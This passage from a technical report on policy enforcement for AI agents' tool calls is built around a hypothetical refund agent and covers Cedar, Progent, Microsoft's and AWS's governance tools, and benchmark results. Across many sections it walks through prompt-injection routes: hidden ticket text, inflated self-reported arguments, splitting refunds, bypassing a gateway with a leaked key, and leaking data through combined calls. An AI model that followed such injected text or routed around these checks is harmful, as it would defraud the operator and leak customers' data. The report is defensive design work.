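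Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline. It used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August with the integration's stolen credential. They spent part of the next few days counting records and looking up the system's usage limits, then copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. That text contained 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens, which gave access to its services. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. It learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after the vendor revoked the connections.

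Shorter access-token lifetimes would have given only limited protection. The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which the attacker could have used to replace expired access tokens during the five days between the first login and the final export. The export itself would have fitted within the life of a five-minute token. A narrower scope would probably have helped more, because a chatbot that passes on visitors' messages presumably has little need to copy every support case. Cloudflare also recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses, which would have blocked logins from the attacker's own servers but not from inside Drift's environment.

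According to these accounts, the attacker ran ordinary database queries with Drift's credentials, so no improvement to Drift's model or its instructions would have prevented the theft. The retailer would face the same risk if an outside company hosted its refund agent and stored the tokens. It should therefore limit those tokens to assigned tickets and make sure it can revoke them itself.

### Why a scope cannot express the $100 limit

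A scope such as `refunds:write` is a label. The refund server compares the labels in the token with the label that the operation requires. A refund of $38 and a refund of $400 are the same operation, so the token passes for both. Each of the following calls would pass the scope check with the same token:

| Proposed refund | Scope check | Decision under the retailer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| $38 on the sender's order | Pass | Allow |
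| $80 on the sender's order | Pass | Send to a clerk, because it is above $50 |
| $400 on the sender's order | Pass | Deny, because it is above $100 |
| $38 on another customer's order | Pass | Deny, because the order is not the sender's |
| $38 when the day's refunds total $1,980 | Pass | Deny, because the total would reach $2,018 |

The retailer could invent a scope called `refunds:write:max100`, but the name would have no effect until a developer wrote code to compare the amount in each call with 100. MCP lets a tool server use a call's arguments to decide which scope the call needs, so the refund server could require a second scope for anything above $100. The server's code would still make the comparison, and the scope would only record whether the agent may exceed the limit. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without such code as a common mistake.

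Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a client request permissions with structured fields, such as a maximum amount. The MCP specification does not list this extension among the standards it builds on. Even a token that included the $100 maximum would not be enough to decide the last case in the table, because the day's total changes after the authorisation server issues the token. A short token lifetime cannot replace tracking the total, because the agent at full speed could refund $2,000 in a minute.

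Scopes are still useful for separating kinds of work. If the host uses one token for reading orders, another for refunds and a third for email, someone who steals the order token cannot use it to issue refunds.

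## Writing rules that a policy engine can check

A scope cannot hold the refund agent to $100, so the retailer has to turn the limits in its table into rules. A policy engine must be able to check each rule against recorded facts and return the same answer whenever the facts are the same.

### The decision as a function

Agentao, the agent software that Jin and colleagues designed, defines the decision as a function:

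*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The state is the information the system has apart from the call itself. For a refund, it includes the ticket's sender, the order record and the day's total so far. The function has no separate input for the agent, which is fine when the software runs only one agent. If several of the retailer's agents share an engine, the function needs the agent's identity as a fifth input.

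The engine does not take the model's reasons for making the call as input, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the result. But the model writes the call's arguments, so a careless rule can let it approve its own call. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a support agent may send a reply if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number, so a hidden instruction in a ticket could tell it to write 0.95, and the engine would allow the reply. The retailer's rules should take from the call only what the agent is requesting, such as an order number and an amount, and look up the facts that justify the request in the retailer's own records.

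Each rule in Agentao has a condition on the tool's name, a condition on the arguments, a condition on the state, and an outcome. It applies when all three conditions hold. The engine works in a fixed order:

1. Deny any call that the built-in safety checks treat as unsafe.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny any call that matches a prohibition set for this run.
4. Go through the host organisation's rules and return the outcome of the first one that matches.
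5. Do the same with the rules for the current permission mode.
6. If no rule has matched, ask for confirmation if the tool's description requires it, and otherwise allow the call.

Hard prohibitions come first so that a broad permission further down cannot cancel them. Within step 4, however, the result depends on the order of the rules. If a developer puts "allow refunds to loyalty members" above "deny refunds over $100", a member can get a $400 refund. The retailer should load its absolute limits in step 3 on every run.

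### The refund agent's policy

In pseudocode, the refund column of the retailer's table becomes:

```
For each refund that an agent proposes:

DENY   if any fact needed below is missing
DENY   if the agent is not the refund agent
DENY   if the ticket is closed
DENY   if the order does not belong to the ticket's sender
DENY   if the destination is not the original payment method
DENY   if the amount is $0 or less, or more than $100
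DENY   if the amount exceeds the order's unrefunded balance
DENY   if today's refunds plus this amount exceed $2,000

ASK    a clerk if the amount is more than $50
       or the customer had a refund in the last 30 days,
       unless a clerk approved this exact refund
       in the last 24 hours

ALLOW  the refund
```

Lookups and emails need their own lists, and the engine denies calls to any tool that has no list. The $2,000 line is a simple example of a rule that depends on earlier steps.

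Suppose a customer with no recent refunds writes about a $150 order, and the agent has already refunded $600 that day. It might propose any of these refunds:

| Proposed refund | Line that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $60 to the original card | More than $50 | Ask a clerk |
| $140 to the original card | More than $100 | Deny |
| $38 to an account not on the order | Destination | Deny |

The $140 request never reaches a clerk, so a clerk cannot approve it by mistake. If the retailer does owe the customer $140, a clerk has to pay it under her own login. When a clerk approves the $60 refund, the engine checks the whole list again. If other refunds have meanwhile brought the day's total to $1,950, it denies the refund despite the approval.

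The model also needs to be told about a denial, and the wording can affect what it tries next. Progent, a policy system for tool calls (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), by default invites the model to "try other tools or arguments". That is sensible for an agent that picked the wrong file, but a refund agent might respond by splitting the $140 into three payments of under $50. The first would go through, and the 30-day condition would send the second to a clerk. Agentao instead tells the model not to pursue the denied action by other means. This suits payments better, but the model could ignore that instruction, so only the 30-day condition enforces the limit.

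The $38 request was possible only because the refund tool lets the agent name a destination. If the tool accepted just an order number and an amount, and the payment system looked up the card, the agent could not name another account. The remaining arguments need exact definitions. For example, a rule that compares only the number with 100 would pass a refund of 100 pounds, which is worth more than $100.

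A rule also depends on a correct description of what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who receives that data and what the tool may change. Suppose the refund tool's developer updates it to send customer details to an outside fraud-checking service. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so its calls still pass every refund rule, even though the retailer never agreed to the disclosure. The engine can catch the change only if the developer also updates the contract.

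### One rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon. This Cedar rule covers the refunds that need no clerk, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.ticketOpen &&
  resource.customer == context.ticketSender &&
  context.destination == resource.paymentMethod &&
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
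  context.amountCents <= 5000 &&
  context.amountCents <= resource.unrefundedCents &&
  context.refundsLast30Days == 0 &&
  context.refundedTodayCents + context.amountCents <= 200000
};
```

The principal is the agent, the resource is the order, and the context holds facts that the enforcement point supplies with the request. The symbol `&&` means "and".

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the retailer needs two queries to produce an "ask" result. The retailer adds a second rule that permits refunds of up to $100 if a clerk has approved them. When Cedar denies the first query, the enforcement point sends a second query to check whether the refund would be allowed with a clerk's approval. The $60 refund would be allowed, so that request goes to a clerk. Cedar denies the other two requests on both queries.

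### Default deny, conflicting rules and failures

Under *default deny*, the engine blocks any call that no rule allows. Cedar and Progent work this way. Agentao does so only partly, because step 6 allows an unmatched call unless the tool requires confirmation. If a developer connected a store-credit tool and forgot to mark it as requiring confirmation, the agent could issue credit before anyone had written a rule about it. The retailer can prevent this with a final host rule that denies everything.

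Two rules that match the same call may conflict. In Cedar and Progent, a matching prohibition overrides any permission, regardless of order. A reviewer who finds "forbid refunds over $100" can therefore rely on it without reading the other rules. But adding an exception requires editing the prohibition itself.

Conflicts are harder to see when rules come from different people. Progent evaluates an organisation's permanent rules before the rules for a particular task. Shi and colleagues claim that the combination can never allow more than the permanent rules do, but their procedure does not guarantee this. If the permanent rules don't mention a call, the task's rules decide it and may allow it. Only an explicit prohibition is safe from being overridden, so an organisation must write one for every action it wants to rule out.

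The engine can also fail. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a research prototype that treats every exception and timeout as a denial. Under this rule, an outage of the retailer's engine would stop the agent's refunds, and clerks would have to take over. Allowing calls during an outage would keep customers happier, but an attacker could then escape the policy limits by overloading the engine.

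A policy check can also fail in part, because Cedar skips any rule whose condition causes an error, for instance when a fact is missing. If the skipped rule is a prohibition, the limit it set no longer applies. This is a good reason to put the limits inside the permission, as the rule above does, because an error there blocks the refund.

### What permit-or-deny languages lack

The Agentic Trust Framework expects a Senior agent to notify people after it acts. Cedar can permit the action but has no way to attach the notification to it. Joshi and colleagues argue that governance needs several things that permit-or-deny languages lack, and they built AgenticRei to supply them:

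- An *obligation* is a duty that arises because the engine permitted an action, such as notifying the security chief after installing software.
- A *dispensation* waives an obligation in stated circumstances.
- A *priority* states which of two named rules wins. An organisation can forbid all exports of regulated data and still let through an agent with a waiver from its compliance office.
- A *class hierarchy* lets one rule cover many kinds of data. A ban on reading protected health information also covers treatment plans and genetic test results, if someone has declared them to be subclasses.

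Their financial example combines the first three. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment alone. Approval from a named treasury authority overrides the ban, and the approved payment carries a duty to file a report with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit within 15 days. A dispensation removes that duty if the other party is legally exempt.

The contrast with existing languages is somewhat overstated. Rego, another widely used policy language, can return structured data as well as yes or no, so a policy author could include a duty in the answer, though other software would still have to track whether anyone performed it. Cedar can apply one rule to a whole group of resources, which covers some uses of a class hierarchy. A hierarchy also shifts the maintenance work to classification. If nobody classifies a new type of health record, the ban doesn't apply to it.

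The example also shows how easily experts can write rules that don't match what they mean. The text requires a report when a payment exceeds a reporting threshold, but the printed rules require one for every payment with treasury approval, whatever the amount. The rules also don't permit small payments without approval, so default deny would block them. The example is only an illustration, but the same mistakes in a live policy would cause needless reports and blocked payments. The retailer should test its own rules with requests on either side of every limit, such as $50.00 and $50.01.

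In preliminary measurements on one computer, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds to make a complete decision, including looking up any obligations. The query itself took less than one millisecond, and communication between programs took most of the rest. The delay would not matter to the refund agent, even at full speed.

The prototype has two limits that matter more than its speed. It simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with a trusted list, without verifying a cryptographic signature, so a forged approval with the right name would pass. It also passes obligations to the agent as text added to the tool's result. It records a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it, but the duty still depends on the model that the engine was built not to trust. Joshi and colleagues are working on automating more of this. For simple duties, the retailer could avoid relying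 on the model by having the refund server notify the clerk.

### Rules that a model writes for each task

People can write good rules for the refund agent because it does the same job on every ticket. A personal assistant might book a flight in the morning and sort invoices in the afternoon, and nobody can write a separate policy for every request. Rules broad enough for all its tasks would give it too much access for each one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes, when discussing Progent, that handwritten rules are error-prone.

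Progent has a model write the rules. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow the assistant to read emails and post messages. Once the assistant has looked up the user's account, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the emails then contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the instruction fools the model that writes the rules, that model will propose a rule that allows the assistant to send email.

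Progent checks each proposed change with an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The solver looks for a call that the new policy *P′* would allow and the old one would not. If none exists, then

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. An attacker can therefore never widen the agent's permissions without an approval step, but the solver cannot judge whether an expansion is a good idea. It would flag the permission to read emails in the same way as the permission to forward the inbox.

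Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert them. With GPT-4o acting as the agent and writing the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. To simulate a careless user, the software accepted the first policy and every expansion without anyone checking them. When the first policy was kept unchanged, 2.5 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

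No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would always reject a malicious recipient. Real users would probably do worse, judging by the testers who let through most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code. Progent rarely requires approval, though, since only 6 percent of the policy changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

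Conseca generates a policy for each context and enforces it with ordinary, predictable code, but *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) points out that the policy can differ each time it is generated. Enforcing a bad rule consistently does not correct it. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns rules from an agent's harmless runs before deployment, and names automatic rule generation as the main obstacle to robust enforcement.

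*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks rules before deployment. A model drafts general rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A solver searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would break a stated security requirement, and the model revises the rules until the solver finds none. Administrators then confirm the rules, which stay fixed while the agent runs. A model still supplies some of the facts at runtime, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If it gets one wrong, the engine will apply a verified rule to a false fact.

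Zhang and colleagues compared their system with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives their results for agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
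|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

The newer model resisted most attacks without any defence, so generated rules had fewer attacks to prevent than in the GPT-4o tests. On AgentDyn, Progent's protection made the agent fail more than two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The two systems stopped almost the same number of attacks there, with about four of 280 attempts succeeding against one system and two against the other.

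The test conditions favoured ActGov. Its developers ran the tests and built its rules from half of the attack cases on each benchmark, with human review. They split the cases by task-attack pair, so the same task could appear in both halves. Progent had no such preparation. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 percent of its tasks. An organisation that gives its agent a new kind of work should expect to build and review the rules again.

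A model can also grant too many permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* compared three classifiers, which gave the agent at least one unnecessary permission in 23 to 42 percent of tasks. Such a classifier can still remove a lot of excess access. Limits based on an employee's role cut the risk-weighted total of permissions by 27.9 percent, and adding the classifier that granted unnecessary permissions least often raised the reduction to 84.4 percent. However, the 84.4 percent also counts necessary permissions that the classifier withheld, and the tasks came from an invented company.

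Another reason generated rules fit the refund agent poorly is that Shi and colleagues assume the request from which the model writes the first policy is honest. The refund agent's requests come from customers, any of whom may be trying to cheat. A ticket that asks for refunds on ten old orders could produce a policy that allows all ten, and the solver would have no earlier policy to compare it with. If the retailer wants a model to tailor permissions to each ticket, it should start from the handwritten policy and allow the model only to narrow it.

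## Placing the checks: from the prompt to the resource

A written policy has no effect until some part of the system applies it. Suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket leads the refund agent to propose a $400 refund. The retailer could try to stop the refund in the model's instructions, in the code that runs the agent, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system beneath the agent, or in the service that makes the payment. These places differ in what information a check has and which calls reach it.

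| Place | Information available | What it can stop | What gets past it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything in the model's input | Nothing with certainty; it makes bad proposals rarer | Any call the model proposes anyway | The developer, though strangers' text also influences the model |
| Code in the agent's process | The tool call, the conversation and earlier steps | Calls made through the agent's framework | Direct connections; programs the agent starts; tools set up without the check | The agent's developers |
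| Gateway | The caller's credential, the tool's name and the arguments; sometimes earlier calls | Calls sent through it | Calls on any other connection | A security or platform team |
| Operating system or sandbox | Files, processes and network addresses | Writes and connections by any code in the sandbox | Harmful requests to a permitted address | The infrastructure team |
| Service that holds the resource | Its own records, such as balances and past refunds | Any request for that resource, from any caller | Misuse of other resources; false claims that fit its records | The service's owner, sometimes another company |

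Instructions in the prompt take almost no effort to add, but they cannot block a call. Microsoft tested an agent protected only by safety instructions on 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones. It reports a violation rate of 26.67 percent and says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which would be 12 of 45. Microsoft ran this test to support a product that adds checks outside the model, and other attacks would give a different rate. The retailer should still tell the agent about the $100 limit so that it makes fewer requests that the policy engine has to deny.

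A check in the agent's process usually has the most information. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The program that runs the agent has the whole conversation, so a check there can take the document into account. A gateway has only what that program sends, plus any history the gateway keeps. But an in-process check shares memory with everything else in the process, so an attacker who compromises a library there can replace the check or connect to the payment provider without it.

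A sandbox has less information but restricts any code the agent runs, including scripts the agent wrote itself. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Deploy a Self-Evolving AI Assistant* (2026) describes a sandbox for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The agent can write to only two folders and connect only to listed addresses, and an operator decides whether to allow any others. Kubernetes is a system for running software in containers, which are packages with their own files and processes. In an example from Kubernetes, an administrator owns the template that sets each sandbox's isolation and network rules, and users can only request a copy.

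A sandbox's network rules cannot distinguish a $38 refund from a $400 one, because both go to the same address, normally over an encrypted connection. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026) warns that restricting where an agent can communicate does not make its decisions correct, and that the proxy applying the restriction is one more component to secure and monitor.

The service that holds the resource has the best records. The payment system has a record of everything the retailer has refunded today, whichever program requested it, but it usually has no access to the ticket. Many agents reach such a service through a tool server. Microsoft (2026) offers a package that puts the check inside MCP servers built with .NET, its programming platform. That check applies to every agent that calls the server, but not to a program that calls the payment provider directly.

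### The test of enforcement

A check enforces a limit only if every route to the resource passes through it and the agent cannot change the check. Operating system designers apply a similar test to a *reference monitor*.

Suppose the retailer puts a gateway in front of the refund tool to deny refunds above $100. During testing, a developer stored the payment provider's key in the agent's environment and gave the agent a general tool for sending web requests. Later, the agent reads a hidden instruction to use the key to request a $400 refund. It sends the request straight to the provider, which accepts the key and pays. The gateway applies its rule correctly to every call it receives, but this request bypasses it, so its log shows nothing unusual.

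To close this route, the retailer has to move the key to the refund server and have the provider replace it, since the agent may already have copied the old one into a log or an email. Removing the web-request tool would not be enough, because a compromised library could still read the key. The retailer should also block the agent's network access to the provider, in case another copy of the key turns up. The refund server should refuse calls that do not come through the gateway, so that the agent cannot bypass it.

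The agent must also be unable to change the check, which it could do with permission to edit the policy file or an administrator's credential for the gateway. Sometimes a change elsewhere is enough to bypass the check. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that rules that refer to tools by name may not apply to a tool registered under an unexpected name.

Whether an in-process check is enough depends on the threat. If the refund agent can act only through its three narrow tools, and every call to them passes through the check, the check will stop a misled model from issuing the $400 refund. But an attacker who can run code in the process can bypass it. Coding agents run code routinely, so an in-process check is never enough for them on its own.

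### The Agent Governance Toolkit as a worked system

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose execution rings grade agents by trust score, shows how these parts fit together. Microsoft released it in early April 2026. When an agent proposes a tool call, the toolkit handles it as follows:

1. An adapter intercepts the call. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that adapters attach to extension points that agent frameworks already provide, so developers do not have to rewrite the agent. mosiddi counts more than 20 adapters.
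2. The adapter sends the agent's identity, the proposed action and its arguments to the policy engine.
3. The engine compares the call with rules written in YAML (a plain configuration format), Rego or Cedar. It can also use a classifier to judge whether the action has a dangerous purpose, such as stealing data.
4. Depending on the policy, the toolkit allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. It may also lower the agent's trust score.
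5. The toolkit adds an entry to a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of earlier ones, so that anyone who checks the log can detect later changes.

The engine is *stateless*, meaning it keeps no memory between calls, so each request must carry its own context. An organisation can therefore run many copies without synchronising them. But the refund agent's total for the day has to come from somewhere else, such as the payment system.

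The toolkit includes a gateway for MCP tools. Microsoft says the gateway runs five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure: a deny list, an allow list, forbidden patterns in the arguments, the agent's call budget and human approval. The allow list applies only if it has at least one entry. An administrator who deleted the last entry to forbid everything would instead allow every tool that is not on the deny list, subject to the later checks.

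An organisation can run the policy engine as *middleware*, code in the agent's own process that intercepts proposed tool calls before they run. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) demonstrates this with a loan assistant that has tools for checking credit scores, looking up rates and approving small loans. The middleware's list of permitted tools includes only the first two, so it would block a loan approval. Siddique presents the lack of separate containers and proxies as an advantage because the check adds almost no delay.

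The alternative is a *sidecar*, a separate container next to the agent's. mosiddi describes a deployment with OpenClaw in one container and the toolkit in the other. The separation protects the engine's memory and files from code in the agent's container, but does not force the agent to call the engine. In an integration guide from Microsoft, the agent or its coordinating software calls the sidecar before executing an action. A compromised agent could skip that call, so the guide adds sandbox rules that limit the agent's other connections.

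Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Deployment* explains that the agent and the sidecar share a network namespace, so outside systems receive their traffic from the same address. An outside firewall that let the sidecar reach the payment provider would therefore let the agent reach it too.

A gateway on separate infrastructure avoids this problem. agentgateway (2026), a project that develops such a gateway, argues that a check inside the agent sits in an untrusted domain, and describes running the toolkit with its own gateway. The project has an interest in that conclusion, but it is sound because calls pass through the gateway, so an agent cannot skip the check unless it has another route to the resource.

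### The toolkit's stated limits

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware that does not provide isolation at the operating-system or hardware level. When the middleware runs in the agent's process, the operating system gives both the same rights and won't stop other code in that process from opening a file or connection that the middleware would have denied. Microsoft therefore recommends containers, network rules and restricted cloud permissions beneath the toolkit.

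If nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action by default, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. An error during evaluation, by contrast, blocks the action. The retailer should use the toolkit's strict mode, which denies actions by default, and confirm after every release that a $101 refund fails.

The toolkit does not track the credentials an agent holds. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and keeps it during a second task that does not involve email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task also gets access to email. By the same reasoning, the toolkit would not alert the retailer to a payment key left in the refund agent's environment.

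The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but the toolkit does not verify the result. If the payment provider rejected a $60 refund, the log could still list it as an allowed action that ran. A daily refund total from this log would then be too high, so the retailer should calculate it from the payment records.

Microsoft is less consistent about prompt injection. Its article on MCP claims that the toolkit catches hidden instructions in tools' responses, but the limitations page states that it does not detect indirect injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Organisations should plan according to the limitations page. The toolkit also does not yet detect when several permitted calls are harmful in combination.

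### What the Agent Control Specification adds

A policy engine such as Cedar can decide whether to allow a refund, but developers still have to determine when to call it, which facts to supply and how to apply the decision. They often repeat this work for each agent framework. The Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft (2026) announced on 2 June 2026 as part of the toolkit, standardises this work.

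ACS defines eight points at which the agent's host can request a decision: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and at shutdown. A configuration file, the manifest, sets which policy applies at each point. The retailer could check the amount before a refund call. After an order lookup, it could remove the customer's home address from the record before the model receives it. A check before the lookup could not do this, because the host does not have the record yet.

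At each point, the host supplies a *snapshot*, a structured record of the relevant facts. ACS can add evidence from classifiers and passes everything to the policy engine in a standard format. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| Allow | Continue |
| Warn | Continue, but record or display a warning |
| Deny | Block the action |
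| Escalate | Send it for approval, or block it if no approval system is available |
| Transform | Use an altered version, such as a record with private data removed |

For refunds that need a clerk's approval, the retailer should use "escalate", since a warning would let the payment go ahead.

The main benefit is portability, because a security team can maintain one policy while developers use different frameworks. Microsoft's announcement of the specification includes a manifest that stops an agent from emailing outside recipients, and shows that Python and Node programs get the same denial from it.

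ACS still relies on the host to supply the facts and carry out the verdict, and it keeps no record of earlier calls. If the host wrongly reports that the agent has refunded $0 today, the engine applies the $2,000 rule to that figure and may allow a refund it should deny. If the host ignores a denial, the refund goes ahead. ACS therefore makes decisions more consistent, but when it runs in the agent's process it is still an in-process check. The same inputs produce the same verdict only if the classifiers return the same evidence, which a language model used as a judge may not do. Microsoft labels ACS a public preview and warns that details may change.

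### Amazon's managed gateway

Amazon's AgentCore Policy puts the check outside the agent from the start. AWS made it generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway that AWS operates, and the gateway evaluates each one against Cedar rules before passing it on. A gateway with a policy attached denies any call that no rule permits (AWS, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*). A missing rule would therefore stop the refund agent, whereas Microsoft's toolkit with no policy loaded would let it do anything.

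The gateway also omits a tool from the list it gives the agent if the rules would deny every call to it. The check on the call itself still matters, because a model can guess a tool's name or find it in a ticket. AWS therefore goes too far in claiming that a model cannot attempt to use a tool it does not know exists.

AWS can also analyse how a change to the rules would affect what they permit. In its example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, so the analysis marks the new version as more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The retailer could require a second person to approve any edit with that result.

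This analysis does not check whether the facts in a request are true. One of AWS's sample rules denies refunds requested more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the call's arguments, so the model could supply a more recent one. The retailer's rule should use the date in the order record.

AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a log-only mode that records decisions without blocking anything, and advises customers to test their policies in it first. This is sensible, but a retailer that forgets to switch to enforcement will only log the refunds that its rules should have blocked. AWS also lets customers put individual rules in log-only mode, where they never affect the decision.

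Cedar evaluates each request on its own. AWS introduced Dogwood, an open-source language compatible with Cedar, in August 2026 (InfoQ, 2026) to let rules use earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that Dogwood's history covers a single session and that the caller chooses the session's identifier. If the retailer's software starts a session for every ticket, the gateway counts each ticket's refunds separately and cannot hold the agent to $2,000 a day. Using one session for the whole day would fix this, but AWS ends the session whenever someone adds or updates a history-based rule, which would reset the total to zero. The payment system is a better place for the daily limit.

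The gateway evaluates only the traffic sent through it. AWS describes it as a single checkpoint that the model cannot circumvent, which is true only if the agent has no other route. An agent that holds the payment provider's key could bypass the AWS gateway as easily as the retailer's own.

### Rule evaluation and total delay

Developers often advertise how quickly their software evaluates rules, but an agent has to wait for the entire check. The delay is roughly

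*T* = *T*(network) + *T*(fetching facts) + *T*(rules) + *T*(logging),

plus any time spent waiting for a person. All the figures below come from the developers of the products.

| Check | Developer's figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, rules only | Median 0.009 ms; 99th percentile 0.032 ms | One process, no network |
| Microsoft, full toolkit | Median 0.069 ms; 99th percentile 0.416 ms | The same, plus trust score, ring check and audit log |
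| Microsoft, messages between distributed agents | 5–50 ms | Signature checks and network |
| PolicyLayer, hosted service | Under 100 ms | Looking up limits and reserving the amount on a server in the same region |

In its launch post, Microsoft claims that 99 percent of policy evaluations take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) supports this for evaluating the rules alone, but the 99th percentile for the full toolkit is about 0.4 milliseconds. Most of the extra time goes into the tamper-evident log. Microsoft ran the benchmark on one Windows computer and excluded network traffic and other input and output, so the results do not predict how much delay a sidecar or gateway would add.

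PolicyLayer, which sells its hosted check, says its figures come from 1.2 million transactions by three customers over 90 days. They cover much more work than Microsoft's, so the comparison doesn't show which engine is faster. It suggests that most of the delay in a remote check comes from communication and lookups rather than evaluating the rules.

Even when the refund agent is making payments at full speed, a 100-millisecond check would take only about 3 percent of the time between them. Microsoft estimates that a single model call already takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. Speed therefore gives the retailer little reason to keep the check in the agent's process. Delay matters more for a coding agent that reads 500 files in a task, because a 100-millisecond remote check on each read would add 50 seconds.

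### A layered design for the refund agent

The retailer can put each limit where the facts it depends on are available, and repeat the most important limits elsewhere. In this design, the refund server and the payment provider both protect the resource.

| Place | What the retailer puts there | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The limits, and an instruction to treat ticket text as claims | Needless or badly chosen proposals |
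| Agent's process | Only the lookup, refund and email tools; a check for malformed calls; no payment key | Mistakes that the host can catch early |
| Sandbox | No command line; connections only to the model provider, the authorisation server and the gateway | Code that bypasses the in-process check |
| Gateway | Deny by default; a $100 limit; a log of every decision | A misled model that proposes a forbidden call |
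| Refund server | Order ownership, unrefunded balance, approval conditions, the $100 and $2,000 limits, and the payment key | False arguments or a faulty gateway rule |
| Payment provider | A key that can only issue refunds and works only from the refund server's address | A stolen key |

The refund server must identify whose ticket the agent is handling. If the model wrote the ticket number into its call, hidden text could lead it to write another customer's number. The authorisation server should instead put the ticket number in the signed token it issues for that ticket, so the refund server can look up the sender itself. An attacker who controlled the agent's process might still obtain tokens for other open tickets, but the refund server's limits would cap the loss.

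If the retailer cannot build everything at once, it should start with the refund server, because every refund should pass through that server, which can look up the facts required to apply the rules. Next, the retailer should remove the agent's access to the payment key and restrict its network access. For one agent with three tools, a gateway adds less protection than these steps. It becomes more useful when the retailer has dozens of agents and wants to manage their permissions in one place.

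Because the $100 limit is set in both the gateway and the refund server, staff must change both settings to raise it. If they change only the gateway, the refund server will keep denying larger refunds, which is inconvenient but loses no money.

The retailer should test for routes around the checks from inside the agent's container, with payments disabled. A test program should try to connect directly to the provider, call the refund server without the gateway, start another program with the gateway settings removed, and edit the policy. Every attempt should fail. The retailer should repeat the test after each release, because one new credential or network rule can open a new route.

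## When permitted tool calls add up to a forbidden result

The refund agent may read a customer's order record and send email. To keep these permissions from combining into a leak, the retailer has allowed only template messages to the customer who opened the ticket. Suppose the retailer now lets the agent write to couriers about damaged parcels in its own words. The agent reads an order record and asks the courier what happened. An attacker who controls the courier's mailbox replies that the claim requires the customer's full order history, and the agent sends it. The agent was allowed to look up the history and to email the courier, but together the two calls leaked the customer's data outside the company.

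Checks on single calls miss this because each service has half of the facts. The order database records only the lookup, and the mail server records only the email. A gateway handles both calls, but if it evaluates them separately, it finds nothing wrong with either. *ChainWatch* (2026), a design for detecting such sequences, describes an attack of this kind on coding agents. An attacker posts a malicious issue, such as a fake bug report, in a public GitHub repository. A developer's agent reads it and copies private code into a public pull request. An agent can also leak data without an attacker, for instance by attaching the whole order history because that seems helpful.

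The system can enforce the $2,000 daily limit by adding up amounts, but to stop the leak, it has to track what the agent has read and where that information is going.

### What Microsoft's toolkit checks

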